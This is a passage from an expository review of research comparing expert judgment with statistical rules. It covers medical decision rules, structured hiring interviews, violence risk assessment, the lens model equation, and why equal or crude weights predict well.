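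According to the review, the rule was better on at least one measure and no worse on the other in 7 of the 41 comparisons, and the doctor was better in this sense in 14. In 16, statistical tests found no clear difference, and in the other 4 each method was better on one measure. Doctors were better on both measures in one comparison, and rules in none. Some of the 16 ties are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because tests can miss real differences in small samples, and the tuberculosis study included only 11 patients with the disease.

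The largest study shows why it is often wrong to call either method more accurate. It followed 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, 561 of whom had one. Doctors would have cleared 67 percent of the patients, including about 160 with a clot. A rule called PERC would have cleared only 24 percent, including about 25 with a clot. The rule would have caught about 135 more clots but sent about 3,500 more people for tests. In another study, of 7,940 patients, doctors and a rule called the Wells score cleared almost the same share of patients and missed almost the same share of clots. But the Wells score includes the doctor's judgment, adding three points if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis.

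In nearly all of these studies, the doctor at the bedside had more information than the rule. In 33 of the 41 comparisons, doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, often one that included the items in the rule, and a researcher usually worked out the rule's result. The doctor therefore had the same facts as the rule, plus anything else learned by examining and talking to the patient. The form may also have made the doctors more careful than usual. By the standard that Dawes and colleagues set, a win for the doctor under these conditions can't show that doctors combine evidence better than the rule, though it can show that a hospital would lose something by replacing doctors with the rule.

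Studies that compare doctors with rules are uncertain evidence, because doctors may behave differently in a study than in practice. In one study of 647 patients with injured ankles or feet, doctors said that 62 percent needed no X-ray, and missed one of the 41 fractures. The Ottawa rules also missed one, but would have spared only 24 percent an X-ray. However, the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so a wrong answer would do no harm. Sanders and colleagues contrast this with a randomized trial in which the decision had consequences. There, emergency doctors who decided for themselves sent 99.6 percent of patients for an X-ray, and those who applied the Ottawa rules sent 79 percent. Other flaws favored the rules, since researchers often applied a rule to old records without making clear whether they already knew the diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues judged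 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts.

Results are similarly close for prognosis, the prediction of what will happen to a patient. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. In 124 direct comparisons, the model did better in 31, the doctor did better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. In the review by Grove and colleagues, experts won only 8 of 136 studies. The two counts aren't fully comparable, since one study can supply many of the 124 comparisons. The newer evidence is also poor, because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. Still, these figures make it hard to maintain that experts almost never win.

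The doctors' main weakness was calibration, meaning how well predicted rates match actual ones. Only four studies compared models and doctors on this, and the models did better. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in surgeons. In a study of 5,099 heart patients, about 3 percent died within a month of the operation. The surgeons' predictions were 1.64 times too high on average, while a scoring tool's were 1.3 times too high. The tool also ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.78 against the surgeons' 0.73.

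Yang and colleagues reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients and found that scoring tools usually had a small advantage over surgeons. Five studies added the surgeon's own estimate to the formula. On average, the combined formula's AUC was 0.07 higher than the surgeon's and 0.04 higher than the tool's alone. The estimate could have improved the formula only if the surgeon knew something that the tool's other items missed. So Allport was right, at least in surgery, that experts know such things. But the studies used that knowledge by giving the surgeon's estimate a weight in the formula, as Meehl would have recommended.

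One of the studies also tested feedback. Surgeons predicted complications for one set of patients, learned those patients' outcomes, and then made predictions for a second set. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. Experience without organized feedback improved predictions less reliably. Junior surgeons did better than consultants in the same study, although consultants did better in three others.

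Examining a patient in person doesn't guarantee that an expert will predict better than a model. *Algorithm Versus Expert*, a 2024 study of surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful condition of the wrist, compared surgeons with a model that predicted how much patients' symptoms would improve. The surgeons had examined the patients and could see, for example, whether the muscle at the base of the thumb had wasted. The model lacked these findings but used patients' answers to questionnaires, which surgeons don't systematically collect. The model was more accurate. The surgeons overestimated both how bad the symptoms were before the operation and how much it would help.

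### Recht's argument that the contest is rigged

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts that statistical rules have usually matched or beaten experts, but thinks the way they are compared makes this almost inevitable. Meehl's comparison uses questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. The evidence must be machine-readable, and each method's score is its average result over many cases. Recht shows that under these conditions the best possible method is a statistical rule.

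The proof starts with one group of identical cases. Take 100 prisoners whose files contain exactly the same entries, and suppose that 30 of them will violate parole. Someone who has only the files can't tell these prisoners apart, so has no basis for giving them different predictions. Call the prediction p, the share who violate q, and the penalty for a prediction S. S(p, 1) is the penalty when the prisoner violates parole and S(p, 0) the penalty when the prisoner doesn't. The average penalty for the group is

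q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The only fact about the prisoners in this expression is q, the rate of violation in the group. Once someone has chosen the penalty, the best prediction depends only on that rate.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best prediction is "no violation" for everybody, which is wrong 30 times. An expert who reads the same files and calls 20 of the prisoners violators on a hunch will be wrong about 38 times on average. If the predictions are probabilities, a common penalty is the Brier score, the square of the distance between the prediction and the result. The average penalty is then

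q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. A prediction of 0.3 costs 0.21 on average, and a prediction of 0.5 or 0.1 costs 0.25. The average for the whole prison is just the average over all such groups, weighted by their size, so whoever makes the best prediction in each group also gets the best result overall. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": choosing the measure of success already determines the best way to decide.

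A rule based on rates is still the best method even when some mistakes are worse than others, such as when a hospital sets the penalty for a missed clot at 50 times the penalty for a needless scan. The expert can improve on the rule only by having evidence that isn't in the file, or by considering something that the penalty leaves out. Recht thinks the latter is common, and says that family doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score doesn't capture.

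The proof applies to an ideal rule, whose maker knows the true rate in every group, and nobody has such a rule. If each of Burgess's 21 factors either earns a point or doesn't, there are about two million possible combinations. Burgess had only 1,000 men from Joliet, so almost every group would be empty. Real rules instead add up points or weights, which is a guess about how the factors work together, and the proof gives no reason to expect that guess to be better than an expert's. The proof also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Recht himself notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they lose their accuracy within years.

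So the proof can't explain why crude rules do so well. In the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, Wittman's electroshock scale, whose weights were set by judgment, was right for about 81 percent of 343 patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for about 45 percent. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that formulas with far from ideal weights can still predict better than clinicians.

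A better explanation is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg built models of 29 clinicians who judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. On new cases, almost every model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Goldberg used no outcomes to build the models, so their advantage must have come from consistency. The definition of an average doesn't imply that experts are inconsistent, so the contest is less rigged than Recht suggests.

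Recht's argument is stronger for the questions that the contest leaves out. A therapist deciding what to ask a patient next, or working out why the patient has stopped eating, doesn't choose from a short list of answers, and later events may not show which answer was best. Meehl thought that clinicians were indispensable for questions like these. The proof doesn't apply to such questions, because without a list of outcomes and an agreed penalty there is nothing to average. For the same reason, counting correct predictions can't show whether clinicians answer them well.

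## The case for structuring the judgment and leaving the last word to the expert

Some psychologists accept most of the evidence against unaided judgment but still want an expert to make the decision. In their method, the expert fixes the questions in advance, rates each aspect of the case separately, and forms an overall view only after finishing all the ratings. The expert then looks at the ratings together and decides, without having to add them up.

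### Kahneman's army interview

Kahneman tried an early version in the Israeli army, where his own confident assessments of officer candidates had predicted almost nothing. The army's interviewers gave each recruit one overall rating, which also predicted performance poorly. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes the method he introduced in 1956, in which interviewers scored each recruit on six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought, and what was then called "masculine pride". A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings had.

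Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the interviewers accused him of turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six ratings, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give a score from 1 to 5. This intuitive score was useful too, and it and the average of the six ratings together predicted better than either alone.

The best predictor included the interviewer's intuition as one more number, so the interviewer did not have the final say. This result therefore doesn't quite show that experts should have the last word, though people often cite it as support for that. Kahneman also changed both the questions and the way of combining the answers, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each.

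Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony blame the weakness of the old ratings on early impressions, which form quickly and change slowly. An impression is more coherent than the person it describes, so an interviewer who decides that an applicant is outgoing will ask questions that confirm it. Irrelevant things, such as a tall man's deep voice, also influence impressions.

### Interviews that made predictions worse

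Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested how much people can read into an interview. In their first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's earlier grade average, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most also used the same kind of background facts to predict the grades of a student they had not interviewed.

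Predictions correlated at 0.31 with the actual grades when made after an interview and at 0.61 when made without one. The earlier grade average alone correlated at 0.65, and the interviewers already had it, so they would have done better by using it as their prediction.

Some of the interviewees secretly switched to random answers halfway through. Their interviewers could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions. The interviewee looked at the first letters of the question's last two words and answered yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. So "Do you like math?" got a yes, and "Do you like studying?" got a no.

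These interviews went as smoothly as the others. Interviewers rated on a four-point scale whether they had learned something valuable for predicting grades. The average was 3.31 among those who had heard random answers, 3.00 among those who had asked the same kinds of questions and heard the truth, and 3.12 among those who could ask anything. The differences were not statistically significant, so interviewers seemed to find random answers about as informative as honest ones.

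The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they create this illusion. The first experiment used untrained interviewers and only five interviewees, whose grades came from a total of seven semesters. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). But the illusion persisted even after viewers learned that half of the recordings contained random answers, and they judged 19 of the 32 random interviews they had seen to be genuine. In a third experiment, 57 percent of 169 students ranked a random interview above no interview as an aid to accurate prediction.

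Later work by the psychologist Edgar Kausel, which Scientific American reported, also found that interviews made people less accurate and more overconfident when judging candidates. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students, whom the school had already rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that by the end of medical school and a further year of training, these students had done about as well as those the school had initially accepted.

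### What a structured interview fixes

An employer can respond to these findings by dropping the interview, as Dana and colleagues recommend for unstructured ones, or by structuring it. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) use a list of 15 ways to do this in *The Structured Employment Interview*. Seven concern the interview's content, such as asking everyone the same questions, and eight concern the evaluation, such as rating each answer separately. The typical interview in the research they reviewed used about six of the 15, so interviews called "structured" can differ widely.

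The questions usually come from an analysis of what the job requires. Some ask what an applicant would do in an imaginary situation. For example, one set for sawmill workers included a choice between going to work and caring for a sick relative. Others ask what the applicant did in a real past situation. In one meta-analysis, the average validity before any statistical correction was 0.26 for questions about imaginary situations and 0.31 for questions about past behavior. The first type seems to measure mainly job knowledge and the second mainly experience, and researchers commonly recommend using both.

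It is less clear whether interviewers should ask follow-up questions. Strict interviewers ask none, so that every applicant is treated the same, but many practitioners think probing brings out better information. There is almost no research on this, though a 1969 experiment found that interviewers agreed more when they could not probe. Levashina and Michael Campion found in 2007 that probing increased faking, apparently because applicants took the extra questions as hints about which answers mattered. Levashina and colleagues advise interviewers to plan neutral follow-ups in advance and use them only when an answer is clearly inadequate.

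An anchored rating scale describes what an answer at each level sounds like. For a question about work habits, an anchor might be "My work ethic helped set the standard for others". The interviewer picks the anchor closest to what the applicant said. A meta-analysis of 19 studies of past-behavior interviews found an average validity of 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without them. Agreement between raters was 0.77 with the scales and 0.73 without. The scales may not explain all of the difference, because employers who write anchors may also take more care over the rest of the interview. Another study found that when both groups used anchored scales, people who knew the job rated no better than people who didn't, so applying a scale may take much less expertise than writing a good one.

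The 15th item on the list is to combine the ratings statistically, so an employer who followed the whole list would leave no final judgment to the interviewer. Only 11 percent of the interviews in the review used statistical combination.

### How well structured interviews predict

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's famous 1998 summary of hiring methods reported a validity of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. The figures came from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a meta-analysis of 245 correlations based on 86,311 people. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimates to 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

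The old figures were much higher than the correlations in the original studies because researchers had corrected them twice. One correction adjusts for unreliable ratings of job performance. If two supervisors disagree about the same employee, even an excellent interview can't predict both ratings well. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.46.

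The other correction is for range restriction. An employer who interviews 100 people and hires the 50 with the highest scores can compare interview scores with job performance only among those 50. Their scores are closer together, so the correlation is lower than it would be among all 100. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half on a score shrinks its spread to 60 percent of what it was, which calls for raising the correlation by about 67 percent.

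Most studies, however, interview people who already work for the employer and were hired in some other way. About 80 percent of studies across meta-analyses of hiring methods are of this type. These employees' interview scores vary almost as much as applicants' would, so the appropriate correction is usually under 10 percent. McDaniel and colleagues had the figures needed to estimate range restriction for only 14 studies, and applied the resulting correction to every study, which raised the estimates by about 40 percent.

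| Source of estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, raw correlation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for unreliable performance ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Also corrected for range restriction | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Newer studies, pooled in 2014 and corrected again by Sackett and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Sackett and colleagues, combined estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Dropping the doubtful correction lowered both estimates. Adding the newer studies then raised the estimate for structured interviews and lowered the one for unstructured interviews, so the gap is now wider than in 1998. Under the assumptions of the earlier hiring example, structured interviews would give about 70 good hires in every 100 and unstructured interviews about 59, compared with 50 for picking at random.

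These are averages, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that validity varies a lot between settings. They estimate that in about a tenth of settings, validity falls below 0.18 for structured interviews and below about zero for unstructured ones.

The new estimates are still in dispute. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the 2022 ranking of hiring methods corrects some figures for range restriction and not others, so it doesn't compare like with like. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints are unrelated to their principle of leaving a figure alone when nobody knows the right correction. The dispute matters a good deal for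 whether interviews predict better than ability tests, but less for the gap between the two kinds of interview, since Sackett and colleagues treated both the same way.

Structure may not explain the whole gap. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on the new estimates, points out that a good structured interview also asks about the same skills that supervisors later rate. An employer who asked everyone the same irrelevant questions and scored the answers on carefully anchored scales would learn very little. Interviews of any kind also leave most of the differences in employees' job performance unexplained. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, pooled data on more than 30,000 people. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), interviews explained about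 9 percent of the variance in job performance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3.

### From hiring to company decisions

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony think a board considering a takeover is in much the same position as an interviewer. The directors read a long report, form an overall impression as they go, and vote based on that impression. The authors propose a "mediating assessments protocol", named for the separate ratings made after reviewing the evidence and before reaching a decision.

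The team investigating the target company first lists the questions that matter, such as likely cost savings, hidden liabilities, and whether the two companies' cultures fit. It writes a chapter on each and ends it by rating how strongly the evidence counts for or against the deal, regardless of the topic's importance. The directors go through the chapters in order, considering first individually and then together whether to accept each rating. Nobody may comment on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless someone finds a fact that would end the discussion, such as accounting fraud. The directors then discuss the whole deal and vote. Kahneman told The Washington Post, in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, that one essential purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition".

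The protocol sets no weights. Its designers say that executives reject fixed weights because they leave no room for intuition, including a sense of how the criteria affect one another. For example, a brilliant management team may matter little if the product can't work, and a sum of ratings would not reflect that. For such cases, they suggest that the board settle make-or-break questions first.

For decisions that come up often, they recommend comparing each case with earlier ones. A venture capital firm that adopted the approach keeps a list of founders it has met, and asks whether a new founder's technical skills rank among the best six on it or in the second quarter. The comparison is meant to reduce disagreement between colleagues. Companies that check often find that colleagues' evaluations of the same case differ by 50 percent or more.

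The evidence for the protocol comes almost entirely from hiring. Members of the venture capital firm said it saved time and had led to better decisions in several cases, but the authors acknowledge that measuring its effects will take years. A board that buys only a few companies in a decade also has fewer chances to learn which of its ratings were accurate than interviewers, who can learn from hundreds of applicants.

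### Structured judgment about violence

Psychologists who assess offenders and psychiatric patients call a similar approach structured professional judgment. The best-known tool for it is the HCR-20, which Christopher Webster and colleagues in Canada first published in 1995. It lists 20 risk factors for violence. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence and drug use. Five concern their current state, such as insight into their condition, and five concern future circumstances, such as housing and support.

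An assessor uses interviews and records to judge whether each factor is present, partly present or absent. In the current version, the assessor also considers how relevant each factor is to this person, what kinds of violence the person might commit, and what could prevent them. The assessor then judges whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high.

The HCR-20 sets no cutoff or formula for the final risk rating. An evaluator can give a high rating to someone with few of the risk factors, for example because he has announced a plan to kill his former partner. The factors come from research and clinical experience, with no weights fitted to outcomes. The HCR-20 is therefore close to a rubric written by experts, except that evaluators don't have to add up the scores.

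Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon compared the main approaches in a 2009 meta-analysis of 118 samples of sexual offenders. Fitted rules predicted new sexual offenses best, followed by structured professional judgment and then unaided judgment. Their average results convert to AUCs of roughly 0.68, 0.63 and 0.62, respectively. Only a few of the studies tested structured judgment, so its small lead over unaided judgment could easily be chance.

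A 2010 meta-analysis by Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid was more favorable, finding that the HCR-20 predicted violence about as well as fitted tools. But the comparison used total scores, which researchers often calculate by giving each HCR-20 factor 0, 1 or 2 points and adding them up. The result supports the list of factors and the assessors' ratings of them, but doesn't test the final judgment that the tool's developers consider essential.

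### Whether the final judgment adds anything

The gap between 0.42 and 0.19 in the interview studies shows that employers do better when they plan the questions and score the answers. It doesn't show whether an interviewer who has written down all the ratings should then decide or simply add them up. People often mistake evidence that structure improves the collection of information for evidence that the expert should decide.

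In studies that keep the evidence the same and vary only how people combine it, adding it up usually predicts better than weighing it mentally. Kuncel and colleagues found that predictions lost validity when experts combined the evidence in their heads, even if they knew the job. Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues (2018) concluded in *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* that medical school admission interview scores predict later results moderately well (about 0.29 after correction), but that a formula should combine them with the rest of the file.

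A 2003 study by Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart gives some support to leaving the last word to the expert. It followed 100 forensic psychiatric patients released into the community, and found that adding the assessors' final HCR-20 judgments to the total of the item scores improved the prediction of violence. The study was small, and Douglas and Hart had helped write the HCR-20. Still, the result agrees with Kahneman's finding in the army and with the studies in which surgeons' own estimates improved a formula.

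In all of these cases, though, the gain came from combining the expert's overall impression with the ratings. Suppose an interviewer's six ratings of a recruit average 4, and the interviewer's later overall impression is 2. Weighting the average and the impression equally gives 3. An interviewer who has the last word can settle on 2, which gives the six ratings no weight.

Meijer and colleagues discuss both designs. They report that adding the overall impression to the formula as one more item generally makes the decisions neither better nor worse, provided its weight is not too large. They expect that letting the expert change the total would be less accurate, but that experts would be more willing to use it. They think either design should do better than leaving the whole decision to unaided judgment. (Whether experts improve a risk level that a formula has already computed is a question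 with its own evidence.)

### Reasons beyond accuracy

The strongest practical reason to give experts the last word may be that they will otherwise refuse to cooperate. Meijer and colleagues cite research showing that fixed rules threaten people's sense of autonomy and competence, and that diagnosticians want to be able to explain their conclusions as their own. A hospital gains nothing from an accurate formula that its doctors ignore. Applicants' attitudes may matter too. *Applicants' Faith in Recruiters' Intuition Predicts Process Favorability* (Sinclair, 2023) found that people with more faith in recruiters' intuition viewed unstructured interviews more favorably. But these preferences can justify a compromise without being correct. Adding the expert's impression to the formula is also a compromise, and it probably sacrifices less accuracy than giving the expert the last word.

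Structured judgment also makes decisions easier to review. If a takeover fails, the board can look up its ratings, see that it was too optimistic about cost savings, and correct the scale for next time. A named person or group remains responsible for the decision. Unlike a formula, however, the ratings explain only part of the decision. If the directors voted for a deal with poor ratings, the record won't show how they got from the ratings to the vote.

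Clinicians also favor this approach because they want to prevent violence as well as predict it. A nurse can't tell what to do from a total score of 26 out of 40, but a list showing that a patient drinks heavily and will have nowhere to live after discharge suggests two things to work on. If that work succeeds and the patient harms no one, a study of accuracy will count the "high risk" rating as a mistake. Any prediction that staff act on has this problem, including one from a formula. Clinicians need the separate ratings to plan treatment, but a formula could use the same ratings to set the level of risk.

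## Does the evidence for fitted formulas support rubrics that experts write?

Formulas' better record than experts could come from better weights or from greater consistency. Experts usually choose a rubric's weights without checking them against outcomes, so the formulas' record supports rubrics only to the extent that it comes from consistency. If consistency explains most of it, even a quickly written rubric might do almost as well as a fitted formula.

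Researchers can separate the two using an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge can't see a future outcome directly and has to view it through cues, such as test scores or symptoms, as if through a lens. In 1964 other psychologists turned this "lens model" into an equation.

### The lens model equation

Take an admissions officer who predicts first-year grades from three cues: a test score, school grades and a rating of the applicant's reference. A researcher can fit two equations to these cues. One predicts the grades that students went on to get, and the other predicts what the officer will say about each student. The officer's validity, r, then depends on four quantities:

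r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the best weighted sum of the cues and the outcome. It measures how predictable grades are from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the equation that imitates them. It measures how closely the officer sticks to one set of weights.
- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It measures how good the officer's weights are.
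- C concerns what both equations miss. Some students do better than the best equation predicts, and the officer rates some students higher than the officer's usual weights would. C is the correlation between these two kinds of departure.

Suppose G is 0.8, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.1. The first part of the equation is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448. The second part is 0.1 × √(1 − 0.49) × √(1 − 0.64) = 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.043. The officer's validity is the sum, about 0.49.

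An equation that imitates the officer always applies the same weights, so Rs becomes 1, the second part vanishes, and validity is G × Re = 0.56. The best weighted sum of the cues reaches 0.70, which is 0.21 higher than the officer's validity. Replacing the officer with the equation would close 0.07 of that gap through consistency alone. Closing the other 0.14 requires better weights, which in principle take data on outcomes to find.

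The officer would outperform the imitation only if C were above about 0.26. Inconsistency lowers the officer's accuracy by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.112, and C × 0.714 × 0.6 must exceed that loss.

An officer's Rs can be low for two reasons. One is noise, as when the officer gives the same file a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Friday. The other is a consistent policy that no weighted sum can reproduce, such as always marking down applicants with excellent test scores but poor school grades, on the theory that they are lazy. Replacing the officer with a weighted sum removes both the noise and the policy, even if the theory is right.

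A researcher can tell them apart by showing the officer the same files twice. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports that for many common clinical decisions, a weighted sum predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own reliability allows, which would mean that most of the departures are noise.

### Models that beat the judges they imitate

Goldberg worked out all these quantities for the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, using 861 patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality test. The average psychologist's validity was 0.28, and the average model's was 0.31. The models did better than 25 of the 29 psychologists, even though the task should have suited human judgment, because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any sum. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the cases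 and tested it on the rest, the model still did better than the psychologist 72 percent of the time.

A gain of 0.03 is small, and averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient worked better, with a validity of 0.35. A model of that average reached only 0.33. One psychologist's lapses mostly cancel out another's, so the average has little noise left for a model to remove. However, averaging requires 29 people to read every file.

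Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled half a century of lens model studies. They covered 259 tasks, including forecasting hail and predicting which new prison inmates would be violent. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.)

| | Worked example | Goldberg's psychologists | All 259 tasks | 27 tasks with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
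| G, quality of the judge's weights | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Re, predictability of the outcome | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Rs, consistency | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| C, value of the departures | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Judge's validity | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Validity of the judge's model | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Across all the tasks, models did better than judges by about 0.09. But most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues, and 200 of them used novices. In the tasks with experts, the models' average advantage was only 0.01. The experts' average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. With the experts' averages in the equation, inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.09 and their departures from a weighted sum raised it by about 0.06.

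Dawes and colleagues wrote in 1993 that studies had consistently found this leftover part of judgment to be unrelated to accuracy. That claim now looks too strong for experts, but it is less clear what they were doing right. They may have seen patterns that a sum can't express, or used cues that the researchers left out of the equation. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of the second explanation. C was 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them.

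These averages are rough. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the models' validity from the same cases used to build them, so their estimates are slightly too high. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other features of the studies, which may have biased the reviews' estimates.

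The result offers limited support for rubrics, because a model of a judge is also a rule that nobody has fitted to outcomes, and it usually does at least as well as the judge. However, it also preserves the judge's mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. A rubric has the same problem if the committee that writes it includes a shared misconception.

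### Random weights

In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan tested whether the principles a model takes from a judge have any value. For each of several studies, they generated 10,000 sets of weights that were random except for the direction of each cue, so a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favor. Dawes reprinted the results in his 1979 article.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
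|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In two rows, the random weights did about as well as the weights taken from judges' own decisions, and in the other two they did better. Equal weights did better still. So the judges' weights added little or nothing once the direction of each cue was right. The judges in the two middle rows were graduate students, though, so those rows are weak evidence about experienced professionals.

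Yu and Kuncel repeated the exercise with professionals in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020). Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, using interviews, group discussions, tests and simulated office work. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did the job.

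In the largest sample, of 421 candidates, the psychologists' overall ratings had a validity of 0.13. Adding up their seven ratings with equal weights gave 0.22. Random sets of positive weights, each applied to every candidate, averaged 0.24, and all 10,000 sets did better than the psychologists. In a second sample, the overall ratings had a validity of 0.16 and the random sets averaged 0.34. In the third, the overall ratings had a validity of 0.17 and the random sets averaged only 0.18, with about a quarter of them doing worse than the psychologists.

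Yu and Kuncel also drew new random weights for each candidate, so that leadership might count heavily for one and hardly at all for the next. This is about as inconsistent as a method can be while still using the ratings. In the largest sample it averaged 0.12, compared with 0.13 for the psychologists. In the other two samples it averaged 0.16, the same as the psychologists, and 0.09, well below their average.

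This is the closest the hiring research comes to testing rubrics, because the formulas used only experts' ratings on a list of named dimensions. It probably exaggerates how inconsistent any one psychologist was. Each sample pools ratings from 23 to 30 assessors, so two assessors who each used fixed but different weights would look inconsistent when pooled. The companies may also have hired mainly candidates with good overall ratings, and this range restriction would have lowered the psychologists' correlation more than the sums' correlation.

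### Why crude weights work

Two weighted sums of the same items usually rank people in much the same order. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated items, X and Y. If one rule counts X double and the other counts Y double, their scores still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as two measures of ability might, the scores correlate at 0.93, because people who do well on one item also tend to do well on the other.

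A slightly larger example shows what does matter. Suppose a rule has three items with validities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and each pair of items correlates at 0.3. The best weights for these items are in a ratio of about 7 to 4 to 1. With equal weights, the validity of the total is the sum of the items' validities divided by the spread of the total:

(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / √(3 + 6 × 0.3) = 0.9 / 2.19 = 0.41

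| Scoring | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.44 |
| Equal weights | 0.41 |
| Equal weights, with three irrelevant items added | 0.32 |
| Equal weights, with the weakest item scored backwards | 0.32 |
| Equal weights, with the strongest item scored backwards | 0.06 |

Weighting all items equally when the best weights differ sevenfold lowers accuracy by only 0.03. Adding three items unrelated to the outcome or to the other items lowers it three times as much, and scoring the best item in the wrong direction ruins the rule. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the whole trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

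Adding up item scores can also work when the items affect one another. In a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade of gray. The experimenters had set the values by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, so the worth of each feature depended on the others. One participant reached a validity of 0.84 after long practice. An equally weighted sum of the features reached 0.97, even though it ignores the multiplication. The sum worked because more of each feature always meant a higher value. This weakens the argument that a list can't capture a whole whose parts depend on one another. A sum would fail for an item that is good in one case and bad in another, such as a joke, which might be good in a speech but bad in a letter of condolence.

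Fitted weights do better when there are many cases and few items, because chance patterns then distort them less. Dawes puts the threshold at 15 or 20 cases per item. The Illinois data had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue, and equal weights did better than fitted ones, 0.60 to 0.57. The MMPI data had 78 patients per scale, and fitted weights did better, 0.46 to 0.34. Meijer and colleagues report that equal weights often do almost as well as fitted ones if the sample is no larger than about 200 and the best weights are fairly similar to one another.

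Equal weights do badly when one item is much better than the rest. If one item has a validity of 0.5 and two others have 0.1, again with correlations of 0.3 between items, the equally weighted total has a validity of only 0.32. An employer would predict much better by using the strong item alone.

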